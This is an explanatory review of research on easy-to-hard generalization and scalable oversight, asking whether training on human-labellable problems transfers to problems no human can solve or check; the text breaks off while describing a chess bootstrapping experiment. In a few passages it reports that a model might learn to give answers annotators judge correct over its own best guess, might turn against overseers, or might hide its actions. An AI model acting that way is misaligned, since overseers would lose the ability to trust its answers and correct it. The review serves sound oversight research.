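# Whether easy-to-hard results extrapolate to problems beyond all human ability

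## What is being asked, and what does "beyond all human ability" mean?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on data from human annotators, who write out good answers, label solutions right or wrong, or say which of two replies they prefer. The method is only as good as the annotators, who make few mistakes on school arithmetic but many on graduate physics, and who have no answer to write down for an open research question. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems whose work exceeds their supervisors' abilities *scalable oversight*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes ordinary oversight as increasingly insufficient, because the tasks that AI systems perform are growing beyond what people can evaluate.

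One way around this is for people to label only the problems they can answer reliably, and for developers to train only on those labels and hope that what the model learns carries over to the harder problems. OpenAI has presented this as necessary, because if people cannot supervise a system on complex tasks, developers have to make sure that it generalizes as desired from easier tasks that people can supervise. Whether systems will generalize as desired to problems that no human can solve or check is in dispute.

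The experiments on this question use a few common terms. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly written by people. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows, on examples chosen to steer the model towards a task. Zero-shot prompting means asking the model a question without giving it such examples. A reward model is trained to score answers, and developers use its scores to pick the best of many candidates or as the reward when training another model. Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the model being tested.

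Easy-to-hard generalization is improvement on hard problems after training only on easy, reliably labelled ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) separates easy problems from hard ones by how well people can label them. It uses "fine-tuning" loosely, to cover both adjusting the model's internal weights and putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The latter leaves the model unchanged. "Training on easy data" can therefore mean only showing the model a few examples, which affects how much it could learn.

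In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) focus on evaluating solutions rather than producing them. They train a reward model on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and use it to score candidate solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5, for which the training data contain only the questions. They hypothesize that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one, so skill at evaluation should generalize better to harder problems than skill at solving.

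Weak-to-strong generalization is a related line of research with nearly the same aim. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. Easy-to-hard training uses correct labels, but on problems easier than the ones the model ultimately needs to solve. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives a reason to prefer easy-to-hard training in some cases: when people's labels on hard tasks are systematically wrong, training on them rewards a model for reproducing the errors.

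### How researchers score the transfer

Hase and colleagues measure easy-to-hard generalization with a ratio that they call the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test problems. *Unsupervised* is the zero-shot accuracy, *Easy* is the accuracy after training on easy problems, and *Hard* is the accuracy after training on hard ones. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard test problems right zero-shot, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training. Easy training added eight points and hard training added ten, so SGR is 8/10, or 80%. An SGR of 100% would mean that training on easy data worked as well as training on hard data, and 0% would mean that it gave no improvement over zero-shot prompting. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%.

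Such a number can mislead, because the model in the example still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong. The ratio is also unstable when hard training improves accuracy only slightly. If hard training raised accuracy from 50% to just 52%, one percentage point of noise in the easy-trained score would move SGR by 50 points. Sun and colleagues chose not to use this type of ratio because some of their models trained only on easier problems beat models trained on the full range, which would put the ratio above 100%.

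The result also depends on the choice of baseline. The equivalent measure in Burns and colleagues, *performance gap recovered*, uses the weak supervisor's accuracy as its baseline instead of zero-shot accuracy. If that supervisor scored 40%, the same 58% and 60% would give a result of 90%. Hase and colleagues chose the zero-shot baseline because a strong model with no task training can greatly outperform a trained weak one. Measuring from the weak model's score would then count some of the strong model's existing ability as a gain from supervision.

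Without an answer key, none of the three quantities can be measured. *Unsupervised* is the share of hard questions that the model gets right zero-shot, and *Easy* is the same share for a different version of the model, so both require correct answers to score against. *Hard* also requires labelled hard problems to train on. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that ground truth will be missing for superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate, and say that they allow themselves access to it for scientific purposes. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) likewise score every method against the true labels of a held-out test set, and note that real tasks beyond human capability would have no such labels.

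So every published SGR comes from problems that somebody had already answered. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to cases where "almost no amount of human effort" can produce accurate labels, such as unsolved scientific questions.

### Three ways for a problem to be out of reach

Hase and colleagues list five ways a problem can be hard for people. It may need specialised training, or it may take more time. People may feel less certain of their answers. Equally qualified people may disagree while accepting that one answer is right, or a reliable method may exist but be expensive to run. With the partial exception of disagreement, these all describe problems that somebody gets right given enough time and money. "Beyond human ability" suggests something stronger, and writers use it and similar phrases for situations that have little in common.

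In the mildest sense, a problem is beyond human ability when it is **too hard for the available labellers**. In some specialised areas of physics, people who hold or are studying for doctorates get as many as 40% of questions wrong, a figure Hase and colleagues cite from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The specialists who wrote those questions know the answers, so a developer who can't get them labelled by ordinary annotators could still do so by finding the right specialist. This limit therefore depends on the developer's budget. The easy-to-hard experiments all stay within it or only simulate exceeding it, because researchers have labels for the hard problems, withhold them during training and then use them for scoring.

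A problem is **beyond human solving** if no person has been able to produce its answer, though people may be able to check a proposed one. Sun and colleagues have this kind of problem in mind when they compare their unlabelled hard questions to the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. No mathematician has proved or refuted the hypothesis, but mathematicians know what a proof has to do and could check a candidate line by line. During *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, an audience member offered a cleaner example from cryptography. Producing a valid digital signature without the secret key is hopelessly difficult, yet anyone can verify one. The same asymmetry was then claimed for academic research, where it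 is much less obvious.

Checking a model's answers after it produces them can partly replace the missing answer key. If mathematicians verify each proof that a model submits, they can compare its number of successes zero-shot with its number after easy training. They still can't measure the *Hard* term, because they have no solved hard problems to train on, but they can answer the main question of whether easy training helped.

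A problem is **beyond human checking** if no person can reliably tell a correct answer from a wrong one. OpenAI's example is a million lines of extremely complicated code in a programming language that the AI system invented. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows their instructions or whether it is safe to run. Running it might show whether it is safe, but too late to prevent any harm.

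Whether people can check an answer depends on what they are checking and when. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that anyone can see whether a chess program won its game, but people cannot tell whether one of its moves was right once the program plays far better than they do. Similarly, people can check a forecast only after its date has passed. A deeper difficulty arises when the judge lacks the concepts an argument relies on. *AI safety via debate* (2018) suggests, as an illustration, that for some arguments a judge may weigh different lines of evidence correctly only if they understand probabilistic reasoning. More complex arguments might likewise depend on concepts that no living person knows.

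People can detect some errors even on problems beyond all human ability. Fluri and colleagues look for answers that contradict each other. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever the results. But passing such a test doesn't show that a model is right, since its answers can be consistent and all false.

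These thresholds matter because success at one does not imply success at the next. Easy training might help on questions that defeat hired annotators and still do nothing for the Riemann hypothesis, where the missing step may resemble nothing in the easy problems. If a model proved open theorems after easy training, people could still check its proofs and throw out the failed ones, so its record would be much weaker evidence about advice that nobody can sort into good and bad. For the present question, the jump from problems nobody can solve to problems whose answers nobody can check is the larger one, because it removes the means of finding out whether the training worked.

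### Solving a problem and reporting the answer

Two things might carry over from easy problems to hard ones: a greater ability to solve them, and a disposition to report the true answer, to the extent the model has one. Test scores don't separate the two, because a right answer normally requires both and a wrong answer may come from too little of either.

Burns and colleagues hope mainly to get models to report what they already know. Their intuition is that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only needs to bring out that knowledge, which the field calls *elicitation*. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike describes the aim as teaching a model the concept "truth" on questions that people can answer, so that it applies the concept to questions that they cannot. The weak-to-strong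 paper also distinguishes *honesty*, reporting what the model believes, from *truthfulness*, reporting what is true, so an honest model can still be wrong. On a problem it cannot solve, the best it can do is express low confidence, and Canavan and colleagues found no technique that reliably produced both this behaviour and correct answers on problems the model can solve.

The opposite failure, in which a model has the answer but gives another, is harder to see. Anthropic's research recommendations describe it using two reward signals, *R\**, which rewards correct answers, and *R*, which rewards answers that fallible human annotators judge correct. A capable model that trains on *R* and can predict annotators' mistakes may learn to give answers that look right to them instead of its own best guess. On easy problems, where annotators make no mistakes, *R* and *R\** coincide. The labels are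 then reliable, but people can't tell from them whether the model has learned to give correct answers or answers that annotators would judge correct. Anthropic sees some hope in looking instead for a common structure in a model's honest responses, which could let people recognise honesty without being able to judge accuracy.

A model may learn something other than truth from its training. Canavan and colleagues tried a range of techniques on public statements, each labeled for factual correctness and, separately, for political leaning, with the two labels unrelated. Most of the techniques sorted the statements by their politics, even when the prompt was about factual correctness. The researchers could see this because they had both sets of labels. Nobody would have either set for a problem that humans can't check, and Leike concedes that applying such training there is a "leap of faith on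 generalization", which he does not want to take. He adds that we should expect a superhuman model to understand when people are taking that leap, which makes it a natural moment for the model to turn against them.

### The rival claims

Those who expect the trend to continue start from results on problems that people have solved. Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight may be easier than researchers had thought, and Sun and colleagues call their method a promising path to systems that go beyond the frontier of human supervision. The argument assumes that the limit of human ability has no special importance for the model. If training on easy problems brings out knowledge and honest reporting regardless of difficulty, it should keep working on problems that people can't follow. On this view, gains on solved problems are evidence, perhaps strong evidence, of gains on unsolved ones.

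The other side holds that the gains depend on conditions that hold only for problems within human ability. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that transfer falls significantly as the *difficulty gap*, the distance between training and test problems on some stated scale, widens. Burns and colleagues caution that pretraining text already contains human-level performance on the tasks they test, which may make those abilities artificially easy to bring out; superhuman performance may not appear in that text in the same way. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adds that people can correct a system's faults step by step only while they have ground truth to correct it against. If that is right, success on problems with known answers is weak evidence about problems humans cannot solve, and weaker still about problems they cannot check.

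## How large are the measured gains, and do they shrink as the gap widens?

In most published experiments, training on easy problems improves performance on harder ones, often by only a few percentage points. Where researchers tested several difficulty gaps between training and test problems, the improvement usually shrank as the gap widened, and at the widest gaps the training sometimes hurt performance. The first experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models far weaker than today's, so their absolute scores are out of date. The comparisons within each experiment are still useful, and later work is largely a debate about how to interpret them.

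### From grade school to college

Hase and colleagues ran most of their tests on the base version of Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, which was pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Their questions came from four public datasets: ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (limited to high school and college questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences), StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts) and GSM8k (grade-school math word problems).

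They sorted the questions by seven measures of hardness. Six reflect human notions of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of its answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how poorly several smaller models predict the correct answer. The measures agreed poorly with one another, but the model was less accurate on harder questions by almost every measure.

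For each measure, the researchers separated easy questions from hard ones. In ARC, questions from grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and those from grade 8 as hard. In GSM8k, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven. In some experiments, the model saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. In others, it was trained on 160 examples, which left its original weights fixed and trained only a small addition to them. The researchers ran each experiment five times with different training examples.

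With examples in the prompt, SGR on the hard questions was 96% to 100% on ARC, 97% on MMLU, 79% on GSM8k and 72% on StrategyQA. SGR measures the share of a gain, and most of the gains were modest. When the examples and the test questions covered all levels of difficulty, prompting with examples raised accuracy from 86% to 92% on ARC, from 48% to 57% on MMLU and from 62% to 73% on StrategyQA. The gain was much larger on GSM8k, from 5% to 56%, but eight examples could hardly have produced it by teaching the model arithmetic.

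Because the gains are small, the ratios are noisy. The 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 59 points for MMLU and plus or minus 93 for StrategyQA, and the StrategyQA interval includes zero. Hase and colleagues call their results statistically significant, but their table gives p-values of about 0.08 for these two collections, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The ARC estimates, which draw on far more hard questions, are much more precise, but they cover only the gap from the lower grades to eighth grade.

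A test of a wider gap used the same college questions from MMLU but took the training examples from ARC. SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples, compared with 97% with high school examples from MMLU. Part of the drop from 97% to 74% may be due to the change of dataset rather than the difficulty of the examples. The drop from 74% to 57% doesn't have this problem, because both sets of examples come from ARC, but it is small in absolute terms. If training improved accuracy on the college questions about as much as it did on MMLU as a whole, those 17 points of SGR amount to roughly one and a half percentage points of accuracy, or nine of the 603 college questions.

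Hase and colleagues say only that performance "may begin to decline" when the gap is large enough. More surprisingly, ten third-grade science questions gave over half the benefit of ten college questions. They also found SGR near 100% between high school and college for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so transfer over that gap did not get worse as the models grew.

Easy data was the better choice in some conditions. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels cost twice as much, spending a given budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Easy data also did better on MMLU when they mislabeled 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones. This matters when specialists make mistakes, but it does not help with problems that nobody can label. They also could not check whether the test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining text. A model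 that had memorized the hard answers would look as if it had generalized to them.

### Scoring solutions to harder problems

Sun and colleagues used harder material, the competition problems in MATH, and compared models that write solutions with models that judge them. They used 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model specialised in mathematics. Leaving out hard training data only slightly lowered the scores of the models that write solutions. The larger version solved 35.4% of a 500-problem test after fine-tuning on all five difficulty levels and 32.2% after fine-tuning on levels 1 to 3. The smaller version solved 31.4% and 30.0%, respectively. The test covers all five levels, so these averages mix easy and hard problems.

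The judges were reward models that scored a solution's individual steps, its final answer or both. Sun and colleagues had the solution writer produce many attempts at each problem, then chose an answer by majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, or by weighted voting, which counts each attempt in proportion to its reward-model score. With reward models trained only on levels 1 to 3, weighted voting beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones. From this they concluded that evaluators transfer better than generators. The best combination, with 34 billion parameters and 1,024 attempts per problem, reached 52.5% over all levels. Majority voting by models trained on the easy levels had reached at most 46.0%, though with only 256 attempts.

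Researchers can also use a reward model to train the solution writer through reinforcement learning, in which the writer produces answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 28.8% to 34.0% over the whole test, slightly above the 33.0% of the previous best model, whose developers had used all five levels. Most of the gain came from levels 1 to 3, where the score rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5 it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%. The percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the model solved three more of them than before. In a second series, with a different set of training solutions, it solved seven more.

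One variant, iterative DPO, repeatedly trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers. It lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 14.9% to 10.7% when the researchers added unlabelled hard questions to the practice problems. Labelled hard problems might not have helped either, since a model of the same size fine-tuned on all five levels solved only 13.7% of the hard ones. The voting experiments are therefore much better evidence of transfer to hard problems than the reinforcement learning experiments.

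Sun and colleagues repeated the selection experiment on APPS, a collection of programming problems. They trained the 34-billion-parameter model and its reward model on introductory problems, then used the reward model to pick the best of 16 programs. Without selection, a single program was fully correct on 6.0% of interview-level problems, and selection raised this to 10.7%. On competition-level problems, selection raised the share from 1% to 3%, which is two more solved out of the 100 tested.

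*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, an earlier paper by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), tested reward models on a wider variety of tasks. It used 69 pairs of training and test sets in which a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. In six of the pairs, the two sets differ in difficulty, which the paper defines by how many English speakers could evaluate the task. One of the six uses Raven's matrices, intelligence-test puzzles in which a person works out the missing element of a pattern. After training on easy matrices, a model with 30 billion parameters scored 75% on much harder ones, where guessing would give 50%.

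Their paper calls this 75% accuracy in one place and "elicitation" in another, where elicitation means accuracy divided by the best accuracy the model reaches when trained on the test task. That best accuracy was close to 100% on most of the pairs, so the two readings should not differ much. Results were less encouraging on two of the six difficulty pairs, general instructions and programming, which Clymer and colleagues included in a benchmark of 15 pairs chosen partly because ordinary fine-tuning transferred badly across them. They also caution that a model can do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgment, so methods that work on these tasks may fail on superhuman ones.

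### Chess puzzles above a rating of 2000

Chess puzzle ratings give a finer scale of difficulty than school grades or competition levels. In a side experiment to their work on weak supervisors, Burns and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization on puzzles from the website Lichess. The site treats each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle, and rates both with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. A puzzle's rating rises when people fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. Under the Elo formula, every 400 points of difference multiply the odds by ten, so a player rated 800 would have about one chance in a thousand of solving a puzzle rated 2000.

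The researchers fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles of every rating. Each model trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, except at the lowest cutoff, where only 25,000 were available. All the models had seen chess games between players rated 1800 or higher during pretraining, so their zero-shot play was a strong baseline.

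Training on easy puzzles raised the models' overall scores on the test set. They beat their zero-shot scores on puzzles rated well above those they had trained on, often up to 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, however, they matched their zero-shot scores or did slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty here, because a puzzle's rating reflects its whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first.

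Burns and colleagues found a milder version of the effect on language tasks. They defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that answered it correctly and consistently. As they allowed harder questions into the training set, keeping the number of examples and label accuracy constant, test accuracy generally rose. But large models often did well even when trained only on easy questions.

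### Difficulty as models experience it

The most detailed study of the difficulty gap gave the least favourable result. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dropped human judgments of difficulty and estimated it from the answers of thousands of language models. They used item response theory, a set of statistical methods that testing organisations developed for school and university examinations. In the simplest version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly depends on just two numbers:

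P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% if ability is two units above difficulty, and 12% if it is two units below. The formula is called "one-parameter" because each question has only one parameter, β. Software fits all the abilities and difficulties together to the record of right and wrong answers. When every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by how many models got them wrong. Elo ratings use a formula of the same form, so the chess scale is a human counterpart of this one.

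The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that recorded models' scores on standard benchmarks. Each of the study's six benchmarks, which included ARC, GSM8k and the hardest level of MATH, had results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. As a check, they tested newer models not used in the estimates, and those models' scores also fell from one bin to the next.

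They then fine-tuned seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested each resulting model on the other nine. Transfer was best between neighbouring bins and weakened with distance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the model trained on the easiest bin did well on the next few, but its scores fell quickly from the middle of the scale onwards. At wide gaps, scores sometimes fell below the zero-shot score. Training on the hardest questions in BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, likewise made models worse at the easy ones.

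On ARC, training on any one bin changed almost nothing in the others, but on GSM8k, Qwen models transferred moderately well across levels, while Llama models mostly did not. Larger models scored higher overall but transferred no better relative to their own zero-shot scores. Kordi et al. conclude that earlier work, including that of Hase et al. and Sun et al., may have overestimated the effect.

### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

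Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data recovers most of the benefit of training on hard data, but Kordi and colleagues found that it often brings no benefit. The studies differ in at least four ways, which together account for much of the contradiction.

Kordi and colleagues put most weight on the scale used to measure difficulty. In their data, the human measures that Hase and colleagues used correlate only weakly with what models find hard. Most correlations were below 0.3, and the strongest was a rank correlation of 0.56, between difficulty for models and answer length in MATH. For example, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving falls in the hardest tenth of ARC, and two models with 70 billion parameters or more got it wrong. A postgraduate question about depositing thin films falls in the easiest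 tenth of its benchmark.

If the two kinds of difficulty are nearly unrelated, a training set that people consider easy contains questions at every level of difficulty for models. A model trained on it has already practised on problems that are hard for models, so Hase and colleagues' result on problems that are hard for people is weaker evidence of transfer across difficulty. Their experiment is also closer to what developers would do, since developers would choose training problems by what people can label rather than by what models get right.

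But the weak correlations may overstate the mismatch. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty separately for each benchmark, and most benchmarks cover a limited range. ARC stops at eighth grade, for example, and their MATH problems all come from the top level. Two measures can correlate weakly within such a range and still both rank a graduate exam as harder than a third-grade quiz. Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on smaller models' answers, and SGR stayed high, so the choice of scale cannot be the whole explanation.

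The studies also started with different kinds of models. Hase and colleagues reported mainly on a base model, which has had no practice in answering questions and gains a lot from a few examples. Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to answer questions, so further training could improve them less and harm them more.

That difference interacts with how each study measures success. The model in the earlier example scores 50% zero-shot, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training. An instruction-tuned model might score 60%, 59% and 61%. Easy training is two points worse than hard training for both models, but SGR is 80% for the first and minus 100% for the second. Measured against zero-shot, as Kordi and colleagues do it, the first gains eight points and the second loses one. One study could therefore report a success and another a failure even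 if leaving out hard data lowered accuracy by the same amount in both.

The results of Kordi and colleagues cannot be converted into SGR to settle the matter, because they include no score for training and testing at equal difficulty. The researchers left out each model's score on its own training bin, since the model would have been tested on the same questions it was trained on. The nearest substitute is the score of a model trained on a neighbouring bin.

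Finally, a single bin is a small training set. A tenth of ARC is 117 questions, and a tenth of MuSR, a benchmark of long puzzles such as murder mysteries, is about 76. Hase and colleagues trained on similar numbers of questions but did not change the model's original weights. Kordi and colleagues adjusted every weight and trained on the same few questions five times, which can damage abilities the model already had. Their MATH results show how easily this happens. Fine-tuning on the supplied solutions made every model significantly worse than zero-shot, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones the models had written.

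Some of the losses may thus come from the training method rather than the gap. But that alone would not explain why transfer weakens steadily with distance, as the studies agree it does. SGR fell in Hase and colleagues' widest comparison, and the gains in chess disappeared at high ratings. It is still uncertain how steeply transfer declines for a strong model given a large and varied set of easy problems.

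### Training by reinforcement learning

Developers now train reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Several studies from 2026 test whether this training generalizes from easy problems to harder ones. They mostly use artificial tasks, where the researcher can set the difficulty exactly, for example by choosing the number of steps.

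*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several training methods in settings such as training on three-step plans and testing on five-step ones. Training on the easy problems alone improved performance on the hard ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. This offers another reason why Kordi and colleagues, who used only supervised fine-tuning, saw so little transfer. The best method overall was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. But when the researchers changed how they represented the procedure instead of its length, transfer was often close to zero or negative.

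The mixture of training problems matters too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies models that are rewarded only for a correct final answer. Models trained on a mixture of simpler problems solved problems more complex than any in their training. Training only on very simple problems failed. Training only on the complex problems also failed, and the training curves had levelled off, so more time would not have helped. The successful mixture included problems of intermediate complexity, which a single bin in Kordi and colleagues' design leaves out. The study leaves for future work the question of how complex the hardest training problems have to be.

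Newer experiments also define the gap in different ways, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), on logic puzzles, subtracts a model's average accuracy at harder levels from its average accuracy at the levels it trained on. Even before training, zero-shot accuracy on these puzzles falls as difficulty increases, so a model could improve equally at every level and still show a large gap.

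*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) addresses the worry about memorised answers. Its problems give a model the output of a mathematical function and ask for inputs that produce it. The model trains on 18 functions and is tested on six others, so remembering facts about particular functions does not help. The problems get harder along four separate axes, including the number of valid inputs the model must find. However hard they get, a program can check each proposed input by applying the function to it.

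### How far the tests have reached

None of the difficulty scales converts into another. Nobody can say whether the distance from third grade to college is larger than 1,200 Elo points, or how many of Kordi and colleagues' bins either would span. If nobody has ever solved a problem, the scales based on people's or models' answers can show that it is hard but not how hard, because the one-parameter formula fits best with an infinitely large β. When Kordi and colleagues tried a version with four parameters per question, questions that no model had solved landed in the middle of the scale.

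The table gives the widest gap that each of the main studies tested, and who knew the answers.

| Study | Widest gap tested | Result on the hard problems | Who knew the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Third-grade science to college science and mathematics | SGR of 57% | The writers of the exam questions |
| Sun and colleagues | Levels 1–3 to levels 4–5 of competition mathematics | From 14.9% to 16.0% with reinforcement learning; larger gains from weighted voting | The writers of the competition problems |
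| Clymer and colleagues | Easy to hard Raven's matrices | 75%, where guessing gives 50% | The makers of the puzzles |
| Burns and colleagues | Chess puzzles rated up to 800 to puzzles rated 2000 or more | Equal to zero-shot or slightly worse | The puzzle site and its strongest players |
| Kordi and colleagues | Easiest tenth to hardest tenth of a benchmark, by models' answers | Little or no gain, sometimes a loss against zero-shot | The makers of the benchmarks |

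## Can the trend be extended, in one leap or by small steps?

Somebody knew the answer to every problem in these experiments, so any prediction about problems beyond human ability has to extend the results past the data. The simplest argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Training on easy problems has improved performance on harder ones across many subjects, model sizes and school levels.
2. The limit of human ability has no special significance for a model.
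3. So training on easy problems should go on improving performance past that limit.

Hase and colleagues provide most of the evidence for the first premise. They varied model size and the difficulty gap to learn whether AI would become harder to supervise if it came to outperform human experts. They do not draw the argument's conclusion. Each premise is partly true, but the conclusion would not follow even if both were entirely true.

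### How well the premises hold

Hase and colleagues got similar results with Meta's chat version of Llama-2-70b and with two models from other developers, Qwen-72b and Mixtral-8x7b. Easy training data was also only slightly worse than medium-difficulty data. So the first premise has good support within the range they tested.

Other researchers have found different patterns. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* cites two such studies. Pikus and colleagues (2025) used the reinforcement learning method GRPO and got the largest gains from the hardest examples and very little from easy ones. Ding and colleagues (2024) found that training helped most on test problems of the same difficulty as the training problems. The first premise therefore holds for some tasks and training methods but not others.

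The effect of model size also depends on the task, and can reverse from one task to another. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on a weak model's labels, then measured how much of the gap they recovered between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. Larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones on language benchmarks, but less on chess puzzles. When the task was to predict which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This evidence is indirect because the students learned from flawed labels instead of easy problems.

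The second premise is plausible if it means that models won't suddenly fail at the point where people do. Questions from a single school grade range from easy to hard for models, so questions at the limit of human ability may too. Models also don't pass that limit in every task at once. In the 2023 podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike and Filan noted that chat models already knew more facts than any person but were worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper.

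But the mismatch between what humans and models find hard also makes success across school grades weaker evidence of transfer. Using this mismatch to defend the second premise therefore weakens the case for the first.

Once problems exceed human ability, pretraining text no longer contains the solutions and supervisors lose their ability to catch mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expects problems to be especially likely when systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they can then do many more things, including hiding their actions. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Both men are predicting how systems will behave and how well people can oversee them,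 and neither offers a measurement of transfer.

Even if the second premise is true and the limit of human ability has no special effect on a model, the conclusion does not follow. The premise rules out a sudden break in transfer at that limit, but transfer could still decline gradually, starting far below it. Most experiments that test several difficulty gaps show this gradual decline, so the argument depends on how fast transfer declines and whether it levels off.

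### Drawing a curve through two points

The best-known measurement of the decline comes from Hase and colleagues' test on college science and mathematics. SGR was 74% when the training examples came from eighth grade and 57% when they came from third grade, a drop of 3.4 points per grade. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero once the gap between the training examples and the test questions had widened by about 17 more grades.

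A straight line is only one of many curves that pass through the two points. SGR might instead keep a fixed share of its value, 57/74 or about 77%, each time the gap widens by five grades. That curve would gradually flatten but never reach zero. A third curve flattens faster and levels off at 50%. All three fit the measurements exactly but soon give different predictions.

| Grades added to the gap | Straight line | Keeps 77% every five grades | Levels off at 50% |
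|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (measured) | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 5 (measured) | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 10 | 40% | 44% | 52% |
| 15 | 23% | 34% | 51% |
| 20 | 6% | 26% | 50% |
| 25 | −11% | 20% | 50% |

With 25 grades added, the predictions range from half the benefit of hard training to a slightly worse result than no training. The data fit all of these predictions equally well, and would also fit a curve that falls sharply after the second point. The data points are themselves uncertain, since the 17-point drop is a difference of about nine exam questions.

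A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how far along this scale a superhuman problem would be. Hase and colleagues define a question's grade level as the education that would typically enable someone to answer it. No education has enabled anyone to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it has no grade level, and it makes no sense to ask how many grades above college it lies.

Their other measures of hardness don't solve this. Three of them (the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps and the measure based on smaller models) require a known answer. Expert ratings stop at 3 and the scale of thinking skills stops at 5, so an unsolved problem could score no higher than some grade-school science questions. The number of words in a question can be counted without knowing the answer, but by that measure the Riemann hypothesis would be easy, because it takes only a line or two to state.

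Hase and colleagues widened the gap between training and test problems by making the training examples easier, while keeping the test questions at college level. To reach superhuman problems, developers would instead train on the hardest problems that people can label reliably and make the test problems harder. There is no reason to assume that making the test problems five grades harder has the same effect as making the training examples five grades easier.

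In the SGR formula, a fixed test keeps the zero-shot score and the score after hard training the same, so only the score after easy training changes. With a harder test, all three change. Suppose a model solves 1% of some very hard problems zero-shot and would solve 3% after hard training. An SGR of 57% would then mean that easy training raised the score by about 1.1 percentage points. SGR could therefore stay high while the model solved almost none of the problems. If even hard training didn't help, the formula would divide by zero.

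In two of the earlier experiments, on chess puzzles and MMLU-Pro, the test problems got harder while the training problems stayed fixed, and the benefit of easy training faded in both. These results are a better guide to the extrapolation than the school-grade results, and they are evidence against extending the trend in one leap.

### Supervising the next model up

One reply is that people could avoid such a leap by supervising a model slightly more capable than they are, using it to supervise one slightly more capable again, and so on. Burns and colleagues call this *bootstrapping* and describe it as a long-standing idea in alignment research. In his conversation with Filan, Leike outlined a version in which developers would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, whose first job would be to work out how to align the next version of itself. Transfer usually works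 best over short gaps, so a series of small steps might extend supervision further than one large step could.

Burns and colleagues tested the idea on chess puzzles with a series of models of increasing size. They trained only the smallest on correct answers, then had it label more puzzles. They used those labels, including the mistakes, to train a larger model, which then labeled puzzles for a still larger one. The chain passed through two intermediate sizes before it reached the largest model.

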